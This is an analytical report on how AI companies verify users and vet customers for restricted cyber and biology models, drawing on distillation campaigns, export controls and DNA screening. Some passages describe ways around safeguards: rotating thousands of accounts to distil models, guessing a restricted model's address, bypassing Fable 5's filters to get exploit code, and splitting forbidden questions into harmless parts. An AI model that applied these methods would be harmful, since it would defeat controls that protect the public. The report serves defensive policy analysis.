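Anthropic may ask for ID when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or signs that someone is using an account from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. This helps to explain the vague wording on its help page. Anthropic says it bans accounts that fail to verify. Using the check this way is sensible, because a reseller with thousands of accounts in invented names will struggle to produce thousands of matching faces. The check works less well if the reseller has paid real people to open the accounts, since they can take another selfie when asked.

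### Copying models through thousands of accounts

The best figures on false and proxy accounts come from campaigns to copy models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid others from distilling theirs. Distillation takes many answers, so copiers spread their requests over many accounts.

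Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers.

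OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that the company's own models produce before they answer. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July.

| Campaign | Accounts or users | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Anthropic, February) | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges |
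| Alibaba, May to July (Anthropic, September) | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million exchanges |
| Moonshot, over ten days (Anthropic, September) | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests |
| Zhipu, over ten days (Anthropic, September) | 273 | About 770,000 exchanges |
| Partly linked to Moonshot (OpenAI, September) | Over 4,000 on the two peak days, over 15,000 in the wider cluster | 16,000 requests on the two peak days |

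The evidence for who was responsible varies. Anthropic said it had matched network addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but published no evidence for this, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all the activity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

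On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The account numbers don't depend on this dispute, because the AI companies could count suspicious accounts without knowing who controlled them.

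An ID check would make these campaigns more expensive if the company accepted each identity only once. Suppose a copier could pay people $20 each to verify an account. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first disclosure would cost $480,000, and the copier would have to recruit 24,000 people, some of whom might reveal the scheme. But Zhipu's 273 accounts would cost only about $5,500. Each of those accounts averaged about 280 exchanges a day, which a busy developer's software could easily reach.

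A usage limit on each account would have constrained Zhipu more than an ID check, but it would not have affected the peak of the campaign that OpenAI described, which averaged about four requests per user over two days. The two measures work better together, because usage limits force someone copying a model to use many accounts, and ID checks make them recruit people to open those accounts. Companies also look for similar requests across accounts, which can reveal a campaign even when each account looks ordinary.

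Copying also offers a way around an ID check on restricted models. Anthropic said its research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and gave no figures for this claim. If the claim is right, anyone can get some of the capabilities that Anthropic keeps behind an ID check from models that don't require one. Anthropic said it had seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

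### One representative, many users

Organisations add another gap between the verified person and the user. When a bank or a security firm applies for trusted access, OpenAI may check it through an organisation-level process instead of asking each employee for ID. A representative deals with OpenAI, and the organisation decides which of its staff can use the model, so OpenAI never does a face check on most of them.

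This can be reasonable, because an employer usually knows its staff better than an AI company could from a selfie. But the North Korean IT workers took jobs under other people's names, so an employer's list of staff can be wrong. The organisation's contractors may also have access, and the AI company knows even less about them.

Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview, the restricted cyber model it announced on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord group had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg said that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group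 showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and said it was curious.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The contractor's role, the guessed address and the group's harmless intentions depend on Bloomberg's reporting, though the demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model.

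An ID check on customers would not have prevented this, because the group never applied to be a customer. If Bloomberg is right, the contractor's employee already had some legitimate access, and an ID check on that person would have returned the correct name. Limiting the vendor's credentials to named people and the models they needed would have helped more. Hiding a model's address gives little protection when outsiders know how the company names things.

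David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. A rough calculation supports him. If 4,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 98 per cent. Both figures are invented, but similar ones also give a high chance. Lindner also claimed that China must already have the model, but that was a guess.

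OpenAI uses several controls to narrow the gap inside organisations. OpenAI describes these on its support page:

- **Named users.** The organisation agrees a list of approved users with OpenAI, and workspace administrators turn access on for particular roles.
- **Separate projects.** Access through the API works only in a project set up for it, and only an owner of the whole organisation can switch it on. A key that leaks from the company's customer-service chatbot therefore shouldn't open the cyber models.
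- **Approved network addresses.** For GPT-6 Cyber, the organisation's requests must come from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen key should be useless from the thief's own computer.

These controls limit where access can leak, but most of them depend on the organisation running them well. If an administrator puts a whole department in one role, the list of users becomes nearly meaningless. The address check doesn't stop a thief who is already inside the company's network, and the criminals in Anthropic's September report often found the keys while inside their victims' systems.

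OpenAI's published hardware-key rule covers individual members, while organisations follow a separate onboarding process. The first version of the rule let organisations attest instead that their staff logins resisted phishing. Only organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber, so its protection depends heavily on how well they manage their staff and logins.

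## Nationality, profession and legitimate need

Even if an AI company knows who is using an account, it may not know whether that person qualifies for the access they want. A government may allow only its own citizens to use a model. A company may want to give a model only to working virologists, or to help with an attack on a network only if the network's owner has agreed. A photo ID helps a little in establishing citizenship, but hardly at all in establishing someone's profession or the network owner's consent.

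### What an ID leaves out

A passport shows the holder's nationality. An ordinary US driver's licence does not, and US states issue licences, including REAL ID licences that meet federal security standards, to many residents who aren't citizens. Some states on the Canadian border also offer an enhanced licence that only citizens can get. Many governments issue national identity cards only to citizens, but India gives its Aadhaar card to residents, and the card doesn't prove citizenship.

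No common identity document shows why its holder wants access, and hardly any show a profession. Student cards and employee badges might help, but Anthropic rejects them. This is sensible because thousands of universities and employers design their own, so software has nothing reliable to compare them with. A company that wants to know where somebody works has to ask someone else, such as the employer.

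### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its strongest cyber models for defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it let any foreigner use either model.

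Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. He used an "is informed" letter, which allows the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first consulting the public. The law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

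The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government considered the bypass much more serious than Anthropic did. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

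Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same evening, because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its photo ID checks covered only some users and accepted driver's licences as well as passports. The company also couldn't have asked everyone for a passport overnight. Anthropic put the number of people with access to the model in the hundreds of millions (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and close to half of Americans don't have a valid passport.

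A passport check at login would also have missed people who use a model through other software. Businesses build models into their internal tools, sales platforms and software agents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so a foreign employee or contractor may be using a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic would have needed each business customer to sort its own staff by nationality.

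### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

Anthropic publicly wrote that the order covered "foreign nationals", but Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person", which is narrower for individuals. In everyday use, a foreign national is anyone who holds another country's citizenship. Under the US export statute, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, "foreign person" covers any individual except US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and protected individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include refugees and people with political asylum among protected individuals. The legal term also covers organisations not incorporated in the United States. People often use the two terms as synonyms, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, which may be why Anthropic wrote "foreign nationals".

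An Indian engineer with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person, so the letter's wording did not bar her from Fable 5. Her Indian passport would have suggested that she was barred, and no document that Anthropic accepts would have shown her permanent resident status.

| Document | Nationality | Is the holder a foreign person? |
|---|---|---|
| US passport | United States | No |
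| Enhanced US driver's licence | United States | No |
| Ordinary US driver's licence | Not shown | Can't tell |
| Green card | Not shown (it gives the country of birth) | No, while the holder keeps that status |
| Foreign passport | The issuing country's | Usually, but not if the holder also has US citizenship, a green card or protected status |

The table covers only individuals. A US citizen who works for a French company isn't a foreign person, but the company is, so selling the company access would have required a licence even if all its users had American passports.

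Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger the government was worried about. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but the order applied equally to British hospital staff. It didn't cover Americans, so it would not have stopped the three US citizens who rented their identities to overseas workers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

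### How access returned

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps, neither of which involved checking passports. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach someone unapproved. The controls stayed in place for every other organisation and for Fable 5.

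The government was therefore approving organisations and leaving them to manage their employees. An organisation's connections seem to have mattered more than its employees' citizenship. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Before that, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the technique Amazon had found in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models, share information about bypasses quickly,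 commit staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. None of these promises involved checking users' identities.

Better safeguards and closer cooperation seem to have satisfied the government about Fable 5, but for Mythos 5 it first wanted a list of approved organisations. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, because most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which would naturally want its safeguards to get the credit. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* also linked the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In the same period the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved.

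PixelMind AI, a news aggregator, interpreted Anthropic's June change to its privacy policy as preparation for readmitting US citizens who proved their citizenship with an ID, but Anthropic's spokesperson had linked the change to flagged accounts. The government lifted the controls more than a week before the new policy took effect on 8 July, so Anthropic never had to run a citizenship check on this scale.

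It's also unclear whether the order was lawful. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to their country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 sees only the reply, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch", because the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

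The department's best reply is probably that foreign companies can use a model's answers to copy it, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay countered that with ordinary software, engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release. Rozenshtein found the legal basis more plausible. He suggested that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, though he doubted that remote use of a model was an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

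### What trusted access programmes ask for

AI companies also approve many customers one organisation at a time. How much they ask about a customer's work varies by programme.

For individuals in the Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak Access, the published requirements mostly cover identity and account security. In biology, OpenAI asks much more about the work itself. Applicants to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* need a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. In its terms, OpenAI asks for ways to report misconduct, controls on insider risk such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access.

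Applicants confirm these controls by ticking boxes, though OpenAI can ask for documents. A false answer is a breach of contract, which lets OpenAI cut off access and take legal action. Customers also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that violates the terms. An established university has money and a reputation to lose, so it has more reason to answer carefully than a company registered last month.

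OpenAI's specialised biology models, GPT-Rosalind, have two access tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation needs further review to move from Discovery to Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

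Preventing misuse depends heavily on this vetting. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the company's system of trusted access and responsible deployment "the primary safeguard". The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors use and can revoke access. But the model lacks the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers as mainstream models produce them, so if the vetting lets in the wrong customer, OpenAI may only find out afterwards.

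GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was not much more capable than the general GPT-5.5 on most of the risk tests that OpenAI reported. It scored 81.1 per cent on a test of knowledge relevant to biological threats, against 78.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, and did slightly worse at troubleshooting virology experiments. Its lead was bigger in finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, where it scored 53.3 per cent against 44.1. Approval in June therefore mainly gave customers answers that GPT-5.5 would have refused, much as approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber did in May.

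In October 2026, Anthropic's main programme for security work replaced its single level of access with three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants submit details that let Anthropic verify them and their organisation, describe their security work, and attest to the security controls for the tier they want. Anthropic then puts them in the highest tier that the information supports. Individuals can get only Defense access. For Specialized access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into that tier without new approval for the models they already use.

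Anthropic may also turn an organisation down because it can't confirm what the organisation does or because the organisation's main business isn't defence. It considers whether someone could divert the capability or whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so a police contractor's profession could count against it even after it had proved its identity and profession.

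| Programme | Who can apply | What the company asks beyond identity | Conditions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, mainly account security | Individuals need a paid plan and a hardware key |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber (Daybreak Red) | Organisations | Further approval of the organisation | Requests must come from approved network addresses |
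| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose, insider-risk controls | Report suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and laboratories at US universities | Legitimate mission, credible use case, governance, business checks | Internal work by authorised users only |
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals on a paid plan, and organisations | Description of the work, security controls | Phishing-resistant login and no API keys from 15 December 2026 |
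| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | As for Defense, with the controls that this tier requires | Separate approval for work on customers' systems |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | As for Red Team, and no access through third-party platforms |

Most of these programmes ask applicants for a purpose that makes sense for them, which is easier to check than whether it is their real purpose. The programmes also don't establish whether a genuine professional can be trusted.

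### Deciding requests by credentials

The programmes above approve a customer in advance and then open a model or a tier to them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed a finer-grained system that asks for a credential only when a particular answer calls for one. It would work in five steps:

1. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge and rate the risk of each. Work with a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves separate knowledge about obtaining it, growing it and using the equipment.
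2. The AI company chooses a check for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, an ID check unlocks protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and a biosafety certificate unlocks information about viral surface proteins.
3. Software classifies each answer as the model writes it.
4. If the answer belongs to a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials.
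5. A user without the right one gets a refusal and learns which credential they need. If the software is unsure how to classify the answer, the company can provide it but log the exchange for review.

The proposal targets attackers who break a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. A filter that examines only the text will allow each part, because an honest biologist might ask the same thing. Wybitul's system refuses these ambiguous questions by default, so an attacker needs a credential however the questions are worded.

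Wybitul estimated the inconvenience using a million anonymised conversations with Claude. Even if every question about the biology of pathogens required verification, it would affect only 0.85 per cent of conversations. For comparison, an existing safety filter wrongly refused about 0.5 per cent. But 0.85 per cent is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. A virologist might have to verify several times a day, at least until they had the right certificate. Wybitul acknowledged that nobody had validated the classification methods for this purpose.

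The argument is strongest for questions that models already refuse. Honest users can verify and get an answer, or decline and be no worse off than before. But attackers can also apply, so this is safe only if the credential is hard for them to obtain. Three imaginary applicants illustrate how hard that would be.

A graduate student uses a computer to study how antibodies recognise viral proteins. An ID check gives her access to CRISPR protocols, which she doesn't need. The information she does need requires a biosafety certificate, which she may not have because she does no lab work. Wybitul suggested that companies approve people manually when a certificate isn't available in their country, and they could do the same for her. OpenAI's route for GPT-Rosalind would probably suit her better, because the head of her lab applies for the whole group and so vouches for her with knowledge of her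 work. But this academic route is only open to labs at US universities, and one group's approval doesn't extend to another just because its members have email addresses from the same university.

**An independent bug hunter** finds flaws in companies' software and lives on the rewards they pay. He can prove his identity, but he has no employer to vouch for him, and cybersecurity has no universally accepted equivalent of a biosafety certificate. Anthropic invites people like him to apply, but only to its Defense tier, so even an excellent record won't get him Red Team access. Wybitul's system could accept a history of paid bug reports as a credential, because the companies that paid could confirm it. This would disadvantage talented beginners, who have no history yet.

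**A shell company** has a registration, an address and a website, but does no real business and may hide who controls it. Its director can pass the ID check under her own name, truthfully say that she represents the company, and falsely declare that it does vaccine research. Requiring a biosafety certificate would be the first real obstacle, unless the company hired someone who had one.

Sellers of advanced AI chips have faced this problem for longer. Their customers provide an end-use declaration, a statement of what the chips are for. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggested comparing the declaration with public records of the customer's business, but rated this method's effectiveness as low. They gave a medium rating to a more thorough check of a customer's owners, parent companies and executives, including a search of government blacklists.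 Both ratings are their own judgements, not measured success rates. They also warned that the more thorough check can't monitor a customer after the sale.

Some smugglers go well beyond false paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald described a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real machines had gone to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. People willing to build fake servers could easily lie on a form and say they do vaccine research.

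Unlike a chip seller, which usually can't see what customers do with its chips, an AI company receives every request and can compare a customer's declared purpose with the actual use. OpenAI looks for GPT-Rosalind use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". This should catch a customer that claims to make vaccines but uses the model to write malware. It would be much less likely to catch an impostor that asks only what a real vaccine company would ask.

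### How DNA suppliers screen customers

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA run the closest established test of legitimate need. The supplier checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the ordered genetic sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there's a match, staff ask what the DNA is for and where the customer works. They may also ask someone at the customer's institution, such as its biosafety officer, to confirm the answer. The US health department recommended these checks in 2023 guidance.

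The United States has relied mainly on such guidance and on conditions attached to research funding. In 2024 the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. That requirement was due to take effect in spring 2025. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

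DNA screening resembles Wybitul's system, since how closely a supplier examines a customer depends on what the customer orders. It has the same weakness, because a supplier that doesn't recognise a dangerous order won't ask the extra questions. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. This was mostly a failure to recognise the sequence, so it is weak evidence of how well staff judge a customer once they start asking questions.

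DNA suppliers have some advantages that AI companies lack. They receive far fewer requests, so a person can investigate each suspicious one, and scientists who already wait days for DNA can usually tolerate a few more days of checks. Suppliers also ship a physical product, so they can refuse to send it to a private flat. An AI model answers within seconds, and the company can't take the answer back.

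AI companies could still copy the practice of calling the applicant's institution. If the reviewer takes the biosafety officer's number from the university's website instead of the application, the applicant can't easily fake the confirmation. But a three-person start-up with no biosafety officer couldn't pass this check, and many legitimate biology companies begin that way.

### Permission to attack a system

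In biology, legitimate need depends mostly on the customer and their work. In cybersecurity, it also depends on whether the owner of the system has agreed to the user's test, because breaking into a server is ordinary professional work with the owner's permission and usually a crime without it.

In July 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They used a version of the model that relaxes some cyber restrictions for authorised researchers. It wrote a crucial piece of the attack, and the humans carried out the rest. The researchers gained access to some employees' ChatGPT accounts and proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's private code to prove their access, then stopped and reported the flaws. OpenAI fixed its side within 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

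The researchers had permission for this kind of test because OpenAI had invited it through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who find and report flaws. Anthropic could have checked their passports, employer and professional records without learning anything about that permission. Those checks would have given the same results if the researchers had used the same access to break into a hospital.

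OpenAI could also give permission only for its own systems. One of the flaws was in Discourse, forum software that another company makes and many other websites use. Code that was lawful to use against OpenAI's forum might also have worked against forums whose owners had not given permission.

Anthropic deals with part of this by limiting approved customers to work on their own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the model on its clients' systems has to apply separately for each service it offers, and a company officer has to sign off on the application. The firm's clients can't use the model themselves. These rules suit a bank that tests its own software better than they suit bug hunters, who test other people's systems and whom Anthropic also invites to apply.

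An AI company can check some permissions by technical means. To connect an Amazon cloud account to Anthropic's programme, an applicant creates a special role inside that account, which only somebody who controls the account can do. An AI company could also ask a user to put a code on a website before the model tests the site. A bug hunter couldn't do this because they don't control the target, but the company could check the target against the bounty programme's list of covered systems. The code check also wouldn't stop an attacker who had already broken into the site and could post the code.

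Even a perfect check of the target helps only when the model carries out the attack itself. GPT-5.5 refused to attack live addresses even for approved users, so OpenAI didn't have to ask who owned them. But users could still run the code the model wrote wherever they liked.

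## Whether vetting can establish intent and trustworthiness

An applicant whose name, employer and purpose an AI company has confirmed could still be planning to misuse the model, or could start planning it a year later. Companies can try to reduce this risk by searching for applicants' names in sanctions lists, criminal records or press reports. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Serious harm comes from people who intend it.
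2. Their intent leaves traces before they get access.
3. Those traces sit in records under their names.
4. A company that searches the records can therefore keep such people out.

A photo ID check contributes only a reliable name. The rest depends on the three premises, and each has important exceptions.

### Exceptions to the argument

A check for bad intent can't stop people from causing harm through carelessness. An approved developer who accidentally publishes an API key gives whoever finds it access to the model. Laboratories have the same problem. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, all of whom had passed an FBI check. That year it received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. A release is an incident that exposed a worker or let an agent past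 its primary containment. None of the releases made anyone ill, and most were presumably accidents.

Vetting can miss first offenders, who may have done nothing yet that would appear in a record. The US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in a number of major terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. Screening also can't detect an intention that forms later. An engineer may be honest when a company approves her, but furious with her employer or desperate for money two years later.

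Signs of a person's intent may exist without being in any record. In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 people who had carried out shootings in populated places between 2000 and 2013. People around them had noticed, on average, four or five kinds of worrying behaviour, and more than half of the shooters had let somebody know that they intended violence. Relatives, friends and classmates held much of this evidence, and little of it would turn up in a search by name.

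People with no wish to do harm may also act under threat. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory body, considered whether anyone could measure a scientist's vulnerability to coercion. Heavy debt, an affair or numerous foreign contacts might make someone easier to pressure, but NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) concluded that none of these, alone or together, necessarily shows that the person would give in. A researcher with family in a country whose government wants a restricted AI model would be an obvious target, but refusing everyone with relatives abroad would exclude many scientists.

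Organised attackers can choose who applies. An intelligence service would send someone with a clean record, so a records search would work worst against the applicants a company most wants to stop.

### Intent, trustworthiness and competence

"Trusted" access could mean access for people who don't intend harm, people who will behave well in future, or people who know what they are doing, and different evidence is relevant to each.

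Intent is what someone means to do now, and the best evidence of it is usually what they say, buy or ask for. If a user asks a model to help hide an attack on a named hospital, that request is far better evidence of intent than a clean criminal record.

Trustworthiness depends on how someone will act over time, including when they are tempted or under pressure. The main evidence for it is past conduct, such as whether former employers found that the person followed rules and reported their own mistakes. That record takes years to build, so a beginner has little evidence to offer.

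Training certificates and supervised practice are good evidence of competence, the ability to do the work safely, but not of good intent. The biosafety training that makes an honest virologist less likely to have an accident also makes a malicious one more dangerous.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity listed the traits it wanted in people who work with dangerous pathogens. It wanted them to have no felony convictions, terrorist ties or history of professional misconduct, to be emotionally stable with sound judgement, to take safety and security rules seriously, and not to be vulnerable to coercion. The board considered these traits reasonable but found some extremely hard to measure objectively. It was also unsure whether someone with all of them would be less of a threat.

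The questions OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants have more to do with competence and whether anyone else supervises the applicant than with intent.

### Looking for 20 people among 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model, 20 of them mean harm, and vetting flags 80 per cent of those 20 and 1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and the 80 per cent is probably generous because many harmful people have clean records.

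The vetting would flag 16 of the 20 harmful applicants and let in the other four. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,980 honest applicants, so only 1.6 per cent of the people flagged would mean harm.

Most of the people flagged are honest, even though the vetting is right about 99 per cent of the time. Honest applicants outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than there are harmful applicants. For half of the flagged people to mean harm, the vetting could flag only about one honest applicant in 6,250.

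The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a similar calculation for the polygraph, or lie detector, which records responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The calculation uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and compares two settings, one sensitive enough to catch most of the spies and the other strict enough to avoid accusing many loyal employees.

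| | Invented AI vetting | Polygraph, sensitive setting | Polygraph, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful people among them | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| People flagged | 1,016 | 1,606 | 41 |
| Flagged rightly | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Harmful people missed | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The National Research Council had assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the research supported, so real results would probably be worse. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

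Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, usually for conditions that are less rare, and they often have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It said that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against an employee.

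An AI company could follow up similarly by calling a flagged applicant's employer or asking for references. At five hours each, 1,016 reviews would take about three full-time staff a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. Suppose the reviewers correctly refused 80 per cent of the harmful people and wrongly refused 1 per cent of the honest ones. The company would turn away about 13 harmful applicants and only ten honest ones. But it would also let in about seven harmful people instead of four, because the reviewers would clear three whom the first check had caught.

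### FBI checks on laboratory workers

The United States has vetted people who work with dangerous pathogens more thoroughly than any AI company has vetted its users. Anyone who needs unescorted access to a listed pathogen or toxin must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about crimes, drug use, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then searches federal databases for criminal history, possible terrorist ties and immigration status.

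The law bars several categories of people, including anyone under indictment for or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and people with a dishonourable discharge from the military. It also bars anyone committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. A database can record nearly all of these facts. The categories closest to intent cover people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. In 2009 these categories left out people suspected of domestic terrorism, and NSABB recommended adding them.

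The FBI refuses very few people. In 2024 it identified 18 people as barred, while the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, which doesn't show whether they planned to misuse a pathogen. In 2009 NSABB reported that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants fell into a barred category. It took this as a sign that laboratories already screened out unsuitable people, or that the prospect of an FBI check discouraged them from applying. Both explanations are plausible, but the rate would also be low if hardly any dangerous people applied, or if the check missed the ones who did.

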